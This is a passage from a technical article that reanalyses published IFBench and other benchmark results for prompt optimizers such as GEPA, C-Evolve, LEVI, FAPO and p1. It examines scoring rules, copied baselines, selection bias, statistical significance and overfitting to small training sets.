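| GEPA | 38.61% | +1.71 | 52.72% | +4.93 |
| GEPA with merging | 28.23% | −8.67 | 55.95% | +8.16 |
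| MIPROv2 | 36.22% | −0.68 | 49.15% | +1.36 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | not tested | | 52.04% | +4.25 |
| Trace | not tested | | 51.19% | +3.40 |
| TextGrad | not tested | | 48.64% | +0.85 |
| GRPO | 35.88% | −1.02 | not tested | |

Trace and TextGrad also revise prompts using written feedback. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA without merging was the only method that beat the baseline. With GPT-4.1 Mini, every method beat it, and MIPROv2 searching only over instructions came within 0.68 points of GEPA.

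Agrawal and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the IFBench test set has 294 requests, but they do not give the scoring rule there. If each answer either passed or failed, every score would be a multiple of 1/294. Ten of the 15 IFBench scores they published are not, but all 15 are multiples of 1/588. The baseline of 36.90%, for example, is 217/588, or 108.5 out of 294. Half credit for meeting one of two constraints would produce such fractions, and so would running the test set twice with all-or-nothing scoring.

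Half credit is the likelier explanation. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) reuses GEPA's metric to test an optimizer built at Cisco, and averages the scores over three trials. If scoring were all or nothing, each average would be a multiple of 1/882. Four of the paper's nine IFBench averages fall halfway between two such multiples, which half credit allows.

On either reading, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's score from 217/588 to 227/588, a gain equivalent to five requests out of 294. MIPROv2 scored two requests below the baseline and GRPO three below. Agrawal and colleagues ran each method once, and a difference of five requests is small enough to be chance. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA's gain was equivalent to 14.5 requests, or 24 with merging.

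### What the average over six tasks hides

Averaged over six benchmarks, GEPA gained 9.62 points with Qwen3-8B and 12.19 with GPT-4.1 Mini. These averages are much larger than the IFBench gains.

| Benchmark | Task | Gain, Qwen3-8B | Gain, GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions using several Wikipedia articles | +20.00 | +31.00 |
| HoVer | Find the articles needed to check a claim | +17.00 | +5.34 |
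| PUPA | Get help from an outside model without revealing private details | +11.03 | +15.90 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | +4.67 | +10.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | +3.25 | +5.93 |
| IFBench | Satisfy constraints that a program can check | +1.71 | +4.93 |

IFBench had the smallest gain of the six with both models. HotpotQA and HoVer together supplied almost two-thirds of the total gain with Qwen3-8B.

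The seed prompts probably explain much of this pattern. One of the HotpotQA seeds reads "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It leaves out that the query is for a second search, which should find whatever the first one missed. GEPA's evolved prompt explains this at length. The HotpotQA seeds also leave out what kind of answer the scoring program accepts. Kassianik and colleagues optimized the same pipeline with GPT-4.1 Mini, counting only exact matches to the reference as correct. Adding rules that kept answers short raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and then adding a rule that the model must always give an answer raised it to 70.3%.

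Anyone who knew the scoring rule could have written those instructions quickly, so a large part of the gain over the seed prompt on HotpotQA comes from describing the task properly. Because an IFBench request already contains its constraints, the seed prompts leave out much less and a search has less to add.

The comparison with GRPO has a similar problem. Agrawal and colleagues state in their abstract that GEPA beats GRPO with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. This figure matches the IFBench run with Qwen3-8B, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. But GRPO made the model slightly worse on that benchmark, so GEPA could have beaten it without improving the model's score.

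In the GEPA experiment, GRPO had 150 training requests and adjusted only a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. It did far better on IFBench when Pyatkin and colleagues used it to train Tülu 3 on tens of thousands of requests. The GEPA experiment is therefore a fair test of what each method can do with 150 examples, but weak evidence of how prompt evolution compares with reinforcement learning in general.

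### Searches that ended below their starting point

Agrawal and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B to test GEPA's rule for choosing which candidate to rewrite. They replaced the rule with each of two simpler ones and kept the rest of the search the same. On IFBench, always rewriting the candidate with the best average score gave 30.44%. Beam search, which keeps the top four candidates and rewrites those, gave 36.39%. Both are below the 36.90% that the seed prompts scored without any search.

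GEPA's rule therefore beat the best-candidate rule by 8.17 points, but it beat the seed by only 1.71. The other 6.46 points come from the best-candidate rule scoring below the seed.

The search using the best-candidate rule must have found prompts that did at least as well as the seed on the validation set and then much worse on the test. A search that found nothing better than the seed would have returned the seed and scored about 36.9%, so getting stuck can't fully explain the rule's poor result.

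The validation-to-test gap is the gain over the seed prompt on the validation set minus the gain on the test set. Since the validation gain can't be negative, the gap was at least 6.46 points for the best-candidate rule and at least 8.67 points for GEPA with merging, which scored 28.23%, about 25 requests below the baseline. The returned prompts may contain advice that suits the training constraints but hurts on new ones, or they may have scored well on the validation set by chance, or both.

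Agrawal and colleagues attribute the poor merging result to the timing of the merges and the share of rollouts used for them, since they used the same settings for both models, with at most five merges in a run. They did not test this explanation by varying the timing or number of merges, and they leave the question to future work. Badly timed merges would waste rollouts, which might keep the search from improving on the seed, but wasted rollouts alone don't explain why the search selected prompts that scored 8.67 points below the seed on the test.

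With GPT-4.1 Mini, the run with merging beat the run without it by 3.23 points, or 9.5 requests, but merging may not explain the gain. The runs were separate searches, each with its own random choices, so the better one may have produced better rewrites by chance. Zhao and colleagues also found no average gain from merges with this model.

### C-Evolve: three sets of prompts and a selector

*C-Evolve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evolves a group of prompts that work together. Its search keeps three populations, called islands, which develop mostly separately. On IFBench, each candidate is a pair of prompts for the two-call pipeline that GEPA used. At test time, the best candidate from each island produces an answer, and another model call picks the most representative of the three.

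Early in the search, a candidate's score is its own accuracy on the validation set. Later, the search forms groups with one candidate from each island and scores a candidate by the groups it belongs to:

$$s_{\text{vote}}(\Pi)=\frac{1}{|K_\Pi|}\sum_{k\in K_\Pi}\text{acc}(\mathcal{G}_k)$$

Here $K_\Pi$ is the set of sampled groups that contain candidate $\Pi$, and $\text{acc}(\mathcal{G}_k)$ is the accuracy of group $k$ after the selector chooses among its three answers. The search smooths this score over successive iterations because a candidate's partners keep changing. A candidate that is mediocre alone can survive if the groups that contain it are accurate.

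Li and colleagues scored answers all-or-nothing on 294 test requests, so their percentages convert to whole requests.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Requests passed | GPT-4.1 Mini | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 31.29% | 92 | 40.13% | 118 |
| GEPA's published prompts | 34.01% | 100 | 46.59% | 137 |
| AlphaEvolve | 41.15% | 121 | 45.24% | 133 |
| C-Evolve | 43.88% | 129 | 47.96% | 141 |

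AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's system for evolving computer programs. It isn't public, so Li and colleagues wrote their own version for prompts. (Their abstract gives C-Evolve's lead over GEPA on IFBench as 2.73 points. That is its lead over AlphaEvolve with Qwen3-8B, and the lead over GEPA is 9.87.)

Li's team ran the baseline themselves, which is a strength. For GEPA, they scored the best prompts from the GEPA paper instead of running its search. This puts GEPA at a disadvantage with Qwen3-8B, because Agrawal's team had evolved those prompts under different settings. Agrawal's team used a sampling temperature of 0.6, which controls how random the answers are, and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Li's team tested the prompts at a temperature of 1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the settings they had used to evolve their own prompts. With GPT-4.1 Mini, both teams used a temperature of 1, and GEPA's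 prompts beat AlphaEvolve's and came within four requests of C-Evolve.

C-Evolve also used much more computation than GEPA or the baseline. In a version of C-Evolve that scored 42.85%, the search ran for 100 iterations and produced three new candidates in each. It tested every candidate on 300 validation requests, for a total of about 90,000 rollouts, 25 times GEPA's budget. At test time, C-Evolve makes seven model calls per request and the baseline makes two.

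For someone who wants one good system prompt, the candidates' individual scores are more useful than their group score. Used alone with Qwen3-8B, C-Evolve's three final candidates scored 40.47%, 39.79% and 38.77%, or 7 to 9 points above the baseline. Using the selector on all three candidates' answers got ten more requests right than the best candidate did alone. The same selector added nothing to the three best AlphaEvolve candidates, so not every set of three prompts gains from it. However, Li and colleagues did not test the selector on three answers from the seed prompts, and they report one score per method without measuring variation between runs.

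### LEVI and the copied baseline

*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) reports the highest score for Qwen3-8B, 46.33% on IFBench, which is 9.43 points above the baseline. LEVI starts with several deliberately different prompts and archives the best candidate of each kind. To save rollouts, it scores most candidates on only 30 or 40 validation requests. It chooses these requests by testing five starting prompts on the full validation set and looking for a small subset that ranks the five in nearly the same order. The search used 1,870 rollouts, about half of GEPA's budget.

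Tanveer used the same two-call pipeline as GEPA, but he apparently didn't rerun the baseline. His scores for the baseline, MIPROv2 and GEPA match those in the GEPA paper to the second decimal place on all four benchmarks he tested, and the GEPA rollout counts are also identical. Language models sample their answers at random, so a real rerun would almost certainly have given slightly different numbers.

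Copying a baseline is only safe if the new test matches the old one, and here it seems not to. LEVI's score of 46.33% matches 139/300 but no multiple of 1/588, so it seems to come from a set of 300 requests, while the scores beside it come from 294. The two sets of 300 in this line of work are the full IFBench test and the validation set in GEPA's split, and the score alone doesn't show which one Tanveer used. If it was the validation set, the score measures performance on familiar constraints and is weak evidence of performance on new ones.

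The plain baseline under LEVI's conditions is unknown, so LEVI's true gain could be larger or smaller than 9.43 points. When Li's team reran the baseline for this model, they got 31.29%, 5.6 points below the figure Tanveer reports. Tanveer ran each programming experiment with three random seeds but gives a single score for each prompt task.

LEVI's claim to beat GEPA overall also depends on the IFBench score, and IFBench is the one benchmark where the test sets appear to differ. Across the four benchmarks, LEVI averages 62.02% and GEPA 61.28%, but without IFBench, GEPA leads by 1.6 points.

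Copied numbers also get repeated elsewhere. Wizwand's leaderboard *Prompt Optimization on IFBench* lists LEVI first, followed by GEPA, the baseline and MIPROv2, and dates all four results May 2026. A reader could easily assume all four were tested side by side that month.

### FAPO: when the optimizer may write code

FAPO has the largest reported gains. It gives the whole pipeline to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads the failures on training requests, works out which step caused them and proposes a change. The agent tries new prompts first and may change the pipeline itself if they stop helping.

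On IFBench, FAPO added steps of ordinary code after the model's answer, which edit the text to meet the constraints. The average test score was 93.71% with GPT-4.1 Mini, 86.05% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 62.30% with Gemma 3-12B, a small open model from Google. Code can guarantee that an answer meets some constraints, which a system prompt can't do. For example, if a request forbids commas, one line of Python removes every comma.

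These scores are therefore not evidence about evolved prompts. Kassianik and colleagues partly acknowledge this by marking the six comparisons, on IFBench and HoVer, in which FAPO changed the pipeline. FAPO beat GEPA by an average of 33.8 points in those six. In the other 12 comparisons, on other benchmarks, FAPO changed only prompts and its average lead was 4.3 points. The headline average of 14.1 points combines both groups.

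The results also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 28.75 points for Gemma. Kassianik and colleagues attribute the spread to whether a trial happened to discover the pipeline change, so the average may not be close to the result of any actual trial. For example, two trials at 45.7% and one at 95.5% would give the reported average and deviation.

It is also unclear how the code could do so well on unfamiliar constraints. Kassianik and colleagues report that FAPO and GEPA used the same data splits, which would mean the agent saw only training constraints. Code that removes commas, for example, doesn't help when neighbouring words must not share a first letter. A score above 90% would require either very general code or some knowledge of the test constraints.

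### Three measurements of GEPA against a plain baseline

In the FAPO experiments, Kassianik and colleagues reran GEPA's search three times for each model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the reflection model. Their scores and those from the other teams give seven comparisons between GEPA's prompts and a plain baseline on IFBench.

| Measured by | Task model | Plain baseline | GEPA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
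| Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36.90% | 38.61% | +1.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 31.29% | 34.01% | +2.72 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | 47.79% | 52.72% | +4.93 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | 40.13% | 46.59% | +6.46 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | GPT-4.1 Mini | 25.74% | 54.76% | +29.02 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Mini | 24.49% | 48.36% | +23.87 |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Gemma 3-12B | 34.69% | 42.46% | +7.77 |

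GEPA's prompts won all seven comparisons. Two of the three teams were promoting a rival method and had no reason to favor GEPA, so the direction of the result is more believable than if only the GEPA paper had reported it. But the comparisons are not all independent, because Li's team scored the same prompts that Agrawal's team had already tested.

The reported gain for GPT-4.1 Mini ranges from 5 points to 29, and nearly all of the difference comes from the baseline. Kassianik's team got almost the same score for GEPA as Agrawal's team, but their baseline was 22 points lower. Scoring rules can't explain that gap, because Kassianik's team seem to have used half credit. All-or-nothing scoring may account for the lower scores from Li's team.

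Something in their set-up probably lowered the baseline scores. Gemma 3-12B beat both OpenAI models before optimization, which is surprising given the models' general ability. Kassianik and colleagues attribute low baselines for GPT-5.4 Mini to hidden reasoning that used up its token limit, but that doesn't explain the result for GPT-4.1 Mini, which does no hidden reasoning. The software may also have contributed, because the baseline scores are for the first version of the pipeline in FAPO's own code, while GEPA ran inside a DSPy program, which asks the model to reason before answering. If the baseline lacked that request, part of the 29 points comes from DSPy rather than the evolved prompts. Scoring the seed prompts inside the same DSPy program would separate the two effects.

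The baseline in all seven comparisons is also minimal. None of the teams tested a careful hand-written prompt or a single draft by another model on IFBench, so their results don't show whether evolution beats these simpler alternatives.

### What inventors can establish about their own methods

Inventors can show that their method works at least once by finding prompts that beat the seed prompt on requests the search never used. Other people can easily check this result when the inventors publish the prompts. Agrawal's team published theirs, and Li's team then confirmed the result.

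Ranking one optimizer above another takes much more evidence, because inventors know their own method best. They have usually adjusted it many times before the final experiment, while the rival gets its default settings, its old prompts or its old scores. This can bias the result even when everyone acts in good faith. The GEPA experiment guards against one form of this bias by giving GEPA and MIPROv2 similar numbers of rollouts, but that doesn't equalize the attention each method received during development. With only a single run per method, the inventors also can't tell a better method from a luckier search.

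*Lineage Is Memory* (2026) compares a new optimizer with GEPA on seven prompt tasks, using GPT-4.1 Mini. It gives both methods the same cap on task-model calls and runs each ten times, so it can report how often each succeeds. The new optimizer solved its search examples at least as often as a version of GEPA with early stopping on four of the five main tasks, and GEPA did so more often on the fifth. The new optimizer used less than half as many tokens as GEPA in a typical run, because GEPA spent 85% to 98% of its tokens on scoring candidates. These success counts are for the examples used in the search, so they measure how efficiently each method searches, not how well its prompts work on new requests.

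## How much of a gain can be chance, selection or overfitting

GEPA's published gain on IFBench with Qwen3-8B was equivalent to five requests out of 294. The same prompt's score can change by that much if the model is tested on different requests or answers the same requests again.

### The error in one test score

Suppose that a model would pass a share $p$ of all possible requests under a given prompt. A test with $n$ requests only estimates that share, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that either pass or fail. For a pass rate of 37% on 294 requests, it comes to 2.8 points:

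$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.37\times 0.63}{294}}\approx 0.028$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a measured score of 37% is consistent with true pass rates from about 31.5% to 42.5%. GEPA's published scores probably include half credit, which makes the standard error somewhat smaller because a score of one half is closer to the average than a zero or a one.

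Part of the error comes from the choice of test requests, some of which are harder than others. The rest comes from the model's random sampling of answers. Miller separates the two:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of passing a particular request, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its results on that request. Using more requests reduces both parts of the total variance, while averaging several answers to each request reduces only the part from $\sigma^2$. In Miller's illustration, the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two answers per request cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

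Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always gives the same answer, doesn't reduce the total variance. The model may then always pass a request that it used to pass 60% of the time, and never pass one that it used to pass 40% of the time. In Miller's illustration, the variance from the choice of requests triples, and the total is no smaller than with one random answer per request.

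### Two prompts on the same requests

If two prompts' scores each have a standard error of 2.8 points and come from separate sets of requests, their difference has a standard error of $2.8\times\sqrt{2}$, or 4.0 points. A gain would have to reach 7.8 points to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Researchers can detect smaller gains by testing both prompts on the same requests and comparing the results request by request. A hard request is usually hard under both prompts, so much of the luck in the choice of requests cancels out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated how far apart two models' scores had to be to distinguish the difference from chance on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. The gap had to be 11 points when the scores were treated as separate, 8 points when they were paired by problem, and 2 to 4 points when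 they were paired and averaged over many answers per problem. Averaging helps because most of the noise left after pairing usually comes from variation in a model's answers to the same problem.

Wang also found that on many benchmarks, when each model answers each question once, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. On IFBench this would again be 2.8 points, so a gain would need to reach about 5.5 points to be distinguishable from chance. Wang compared different models, and two prompts on one model may agree more often, which would lower this threshold. GEPA's 4.93-point gain with GPT-4.1 Mini is close to 5.5 points, while its 1.71-point gain with Qwen3-8B is far below.

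McNemar's test is the standard paired test for pass/fail results. It uses only the requests on which the two prompts get different results. These are either fixes, where the new prompt passes and the old one fails, or breaks, where the reverse happens. If neither prompt is better, each changed result is equally likely to be a fix or a break. The p-value is the probability of getting a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption.

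*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a small example with 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight results, breaks one and leaves 11 unchanged. The significance test uses only the nine changed results and treats each as a fair coin flip. Of the 512 possible outcomes, 20 are at least as uneven as eight to one in either direction, so the p-value is 20/512, or 0.039.

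The same net gain can therefore be more or less convincing. These are p-values for a net gain of five requests:

| Fixes | Breaks | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 0.55 |

When each answer is scored pass or fail, a net gain of five passes is not statistically significant at the 5% level, even if every answer that passed before still passes with the new prompt. A few will almost inevitably fail, because the model samples new answers on each run, so some results would change even with the same prompt.

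Detecting small gains takes far more requests than IFBench has. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and measured how much the results changed from one version to the next. The difference between versions had a variance of about 0.03 to 0.2 per example. With that variance, a test with one answer per request would need roughly 600 to 3,900 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points.

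### Picking the winner

A search also tends to overstate how good its winner is, because it scores many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that ten candidates all have a true pass rate of 30%, and that the search scores each on its own set of 100 examples. The standard error is 4.6 points, so some candidates will score below 30% and others above it, and the winner's score will almost certainly be above 30% by chance.

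James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated in 2006 that the best of ten equally good options looks better than it is by an average of 1.54 standard errors (reproduced in Ben-Haim, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019). In this example, that is about seven points, so the winner would score 37% on average with a true pass rate of 30%.

| Equally good candidates | Winner's average excess, in standard errors | Excess with 100 examples | Excess with 300 examples |
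|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 4.1 points |

The real figure is smaller, because a search normally scores every candidate on the same validation examples. An easy set of examples raises all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. If half of the variance were shared among candidates, the excess for ten candidates and 100 examples would fall from seven points to five. Real differences in quality also reduce the excess, because the best candidate then wins more often on merit. With three candidates spaced one standard error apart, the excess is 0.22 standard errors, compared with 0.85 when all three are equal.

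Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated the excess for real searches. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of advice for the model, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the task model. For each search, they calculated the difference in score between the chosen candidate and the seed on every validation example, then shifted these differences so that they averaged zero. They flipped the signs at random to simulate candidates with no real advantage, kept the best of as many candidates as the search had scored, and repeated this 20,000 times.

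| Search | Candidates | Validation examples | Median gain from luck alone | 95th percentile | Actual validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 2.6 | 4.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 5.9 | 9.1 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 50 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 100 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

Only GEPA's gain on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, was larger than luck would normally produce, and it was the only one that largely carried over to the test. SkillOpt's six-point gain on the same benchmark looked just as good on validation, but it came from 20 attempts on 50 examples and almost vanished on the test. The simulation is only a rough guide because it treats the candidates as independent, while in a real search each one builds on earlier ones. Even a large validation gain may not carry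 over to the test. When Giummarra and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its HotpotQA validation examples and lost 3.2 on the test.

Hu and Tang measured how the gap between reported and real gains depends on the size of the validation set. They ran GEPA five times per setting with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model, and scored the resulting prompts on 600 examples that the search never used. With 16 validation examples, the reported gain on TREC, a question-classification task, was 38.8 points, and the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' messages by topic, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 examples, the reported and real gains differed by at most three points.

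The excess matters more when the starting prompt is already good, because there is less real improvement to find. When Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from its own best prompt with 16 validation examples, it reported a gain of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. In a similar case from *SPLICE*, a 2026 paper on another optimizer, the chosen prompt beat the seed by 5.9 points on validation and by 0.1 on the test.

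More validation examples made the gains GEPA reported more accurate but did not make its prompts better. On TREC, the real gain after 2,250 task-model calls was 18.5 points with 16 examples and 19.0 with 256. Larger validation sets use up the budget faster, so GEPA found only nine candidates with 256 examples, compared with 91 with 16. MIPROv2, which chooses from a fixed list of instructions, did benefit from the larger set, and its real gain on TREC rose from 5.8 points to 11.4.

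The guarantee of McNemar's test applies only to a single candidate, chosen in advance and tested on fresh examples. Requiring each new candidate to pass the test therefore doesn't solve the problem if the search picks the best of several candidates before testing or reuses the same examples. The test also rejects many real improvements when the validation set is small. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 examples, simple searches that accepted only candidates that passed the test ended 7.4 and 12.3 points worse on TREC than searches that accepted any higher score.

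A better remedy is to score the first and last prompts on fresh examples. Using 64 unused examples removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error of a single estimate from 15.5 points to 5.7. Even then, the result describes only one prompt. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that a claim about an optimization method requires the average performance of the prompts it would return across reruns with new development examples and new random choices. Testing the prompt from a single search on more requests does not measure that average.

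### Separating luck from quality

Selection works badly when luck spreads the candidates' scores more than quality does. Gao and colleagues derive how much each contributes.

A search compares $N$ system prompts on one request. Under system prompt $n$, the task model's answer passes with probability $p_n$. The search collects $M$ answers under each prompt and records the share that pass, $\hat r_n$. This share equals $p_n$ on average, but it varies from one set of answers to the next, with variance $p_n(1-p_n)/M$.

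The quantity that the search can observe is the spread of the recorded shares around their own average $\bar r$:

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\hat r_n-\bar r)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat r_n^2-\bar r^2$$

The expected square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. Applying this to each recorded share, and then to their average, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_n^2]=p_n^2+\frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{M}\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar r^2]=\bar p^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{M}$$

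where $\bar p$ is the average of the true pass rates. Averaging the first expression over the $N$ prompts and subtracting the second leaves a response term $R$, which comes from the randomness of the answers, and a system-prompt term $S$, which comes from real differences in quality:

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=R+S,\qquad R=\frac{N-1}{N^2M}\sum_n p_n(1-p_n),\qquad S=\frac1N\sum_n(p_n-\bar p)^2$$

The response term shrinks as the search collects more answers, while the system-prompt term stays the same. Suppose two system prompts have true pass rates of 60% and 40%. With one answer each, the response term is 0.12 and the system-prompt term is 0.01, so almost all of the visible spread is due to luck. With 100 answers each, the response term falls to 0.0012, and the better prompt is easy to identify.

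In measurements with 16 prompts, Gao and colleagues found that the system-prompt term was the larger of the two on instruction following and the smaller on AIME, the competition-mathematics test. To check whether this term predicts success, they then ran a separate search on each of ten AIME questions. The search improved the score more on questions where pass rates initially differed more among system prompts, and the relationship was roughly linear. These gains were on the training question, so they show that a search can find better prompts for that question, but not that the prompts work on other questions.

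### Why more requests can weaken the signal

When a search scores each system prompt on $K$ requests, with $M$ answers to each, the score is an average of $KM$ results. The variance from randomness in the answers falls as $1/(KM)$. Adding requests therefore reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the true differences between the prompts.

Two system prompts can perform very differently on each of two mathematics questions but have the same average score. For example, under prompt A, the model might solve the first question 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, with the rates reversed under prompt B. Both prompts average 50%, so a search that uses the average can't distinguish them.

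The general case depends on whether prompts that help with one request tend to help with others. Let $v$ be the variance in pass rates among system prompts on a typical single request, and let $c$ be the average covariance between two requests. The covariance is positive if the same prompts do well on both, zero if the effects are unrelated, and negative if a prompt that helps with one tends to hurt on the other. Averaged over all possible sets of $K$ requests, the system-prompt term is

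$$\frac{v}{K}+\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)c$$

If $M$ stays fixed, the noise falls in proportion to $1/K$. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises with more requests when $c$ is positive, stays constant when $c$ is zero and falls when $c$ is negative.

Gao and colleagues found that the ratio fell on AIME as they added questions, which fits a varied test where a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another. The ratio stayed constant on the instruction-following requests. They conclude that these requests are homogeneous, meaning that a system prompt that works well on one tends to work well on others. For example, an instruction to check every constraint could help with both word limits and required keywords.

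However, if the same prompts were better on most requests, $c$ would be positive and the ratio would rise. A constant ratio instead suggests that the prompts' effects on different requests were close to unrelated on average, at least for those 16 prompts. This is still much better for a search than the pattern on AIME, because adding requests does no harm as long as the number of answers grows with them. With a fixed total number of answers, more requests weakened the signal on both datasets.

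### Two mathematics questions instead of thirty

Gao and colleagues developed p1 from this analysis. The method trains on only the few requests whose pass rates differ most among system prompts. It estimates the system-prompt term for every subset of a given size (two requests by default) and keeps the subset with the highest value.

They paired it with a prompt writer, a copy of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning. The writer receives a short, fixed description of the task and writes 16 system prompts at a time. The frozen task model answers the training requests under each prompt, and a variant of GRPO updates the writer's weights to make higher-scoring prompts more likely. Unlike GEPA's reflection model, which reads requests and answers, the writer learns only from scores.

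On AIME, they trained with the 30 questions from 2024 and tested on later years. The baseline is the unoptimised task model, presumably with no system prompt. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training method | Questions used | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 47.03% | 54.38% |
| GEPA | 15 for training, 15 for validation | 46.87% | 54.22% |
| Prompt writer | all 30 | 47.24% | 54.58% |
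| Prompt writer with p1 | best pair | 54.01% | 62.24% |
| Prompt writer with p1 | another pair | 50.10% | 57.24% |
| Prompt writer with p1 | one question | 47.81% | 55.21% |
| Prompt writer with p1 | a different single question | 44.95% | 51.25% |

GEPA and the writer trained on all 30 questions stayed within half a point of the baseline, as the variance analysis predicts. Training on the best pair gained about seven points on the 2025 test and eight on the 2026 test. Randomness in the answers can't explain this gain, because each score averages 64 answers per question. But the results depend heavily on which questions the method keeps. Gao and colleagues tried five subsets with this model, and picking the best of five by its test score brings back the selection problem, though the gain on the 2026 test makes luck a less likely explanation. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best subset improved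 the 2025 score by only 1.35 points, from 35.63% to 36.98%.

### A test on unfamiliar constraints

For the IFBench test, the prompt writer used all 64 of Gao and colleagues' IF-RLVR requests, while GEPA used 32 of them for feedback and 32 for validation. Each method could run for at most three days on four H100 processors. All the published scores correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 294.

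| System prompt | Qwen3-4B | Requests passed | Qwen3-1.7B | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35.03% | 103 | 24.49% | 72 |
| Written by the model before training | 34.69% | 102 | not reported | |
| GEPA | 39.12% | 115 | 30.95% | 91 |
| Trained prompt writer | 39.46% | 116 | 31.97% | 94 |

Most IFBench comparisons don't include a single prompt drafted without search as a baseline. The untrained prompt is one such draft, a long paragraph demanding strict compliance with every constraint. Qwen3-4B passed one request fewer with it than in the baseline run, so the model's gains of 12 and 13 requests with the optimized prompts probably don't come simply from having a system prompt about following instructions. This is only one draft, though, and the best of several might have come closer to the optimized prompts.

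Gao and colleagues don't report how many results the new prompt fixed and how many it broke, which are the counts used in McNemar's test. A net gain of 12 is significant at the 5% level only if the new prompt broke nine results or fewer. If Wang's rule of thumb holds here, about 68 results would have changed, 40 fixed and 28 broken, and the p-value would be about 0.18. For Qwen3-1.7B, the same rule gives p-values of about 0.015 for GEPA's gain of 19 requests and 0.005 for the prompt writer's gain of 22. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the smaller model and suggestive for the larger one.

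Two other results give the Qwen3-4B result some support. The untrained draft scored almost the same as the baseline, which makes it less likely that an unlucky baseline run made both optimized prompts look better than they are. In the preliminary experiments, a prompt from the trained writer scored 38.61%, close to the later score of 39.46%.

GEPA and the trained writer differ by one request with Qwen3-4B and by three with Qwen3-1.7B, which is too little to rank them. Both beat the baseline on constraints that were mostly absent from the training data. GEPA did so even though it scored each candidate on only 32 validation requests, which gave each score a standard error of about eight points.

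### Overfitting to a few requests

On IFBench, p1 made the results worse. Gao and colleagues trained the prompt writer on all 64 requests and then on p1's selections of 16, 4 and 1. They used more answers per request when there were fewer requests, so that each system prompt in the Qwen3-4B runs received 128 answers. The training gain is the rise in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training requests | Training gain, Qwen3-4B | IFBench score, Qwen3-4B | Training gain, Qwen3-1.7B | IFBench score, Qwen3-1.7B |
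|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.15 | 39.46% | 0.05 | 31.97% |
| 16 | 0.18 | 37.41% | 0.09 | 29.25% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 35.71% | 0.13 | 26.53% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 35.37% | 0.27 | 24.83% |

As the training set shrank, the training gain rose and the test score fell. With a single training request, each model passed only one more test request than its baseline. Most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the order of the scores is less likely to be. If training set size made no difference, the four test scores for one model would fall in this order one time in 24, and those for both models would do so one time in 576.

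Overfitting to a single request is a different problem from picking a prompt that scored well by luck. With 128 answers to one request, the standard error of a prompt's score is at most 4.4 points, so a rise of 38 points must be almost entirely real. But the writer found prompts that helped greatly with that request and hardly at all with new ones. Collecting more answers to the same request protects a search against luck, but preventing this kind of overfitting requires more varied requests.

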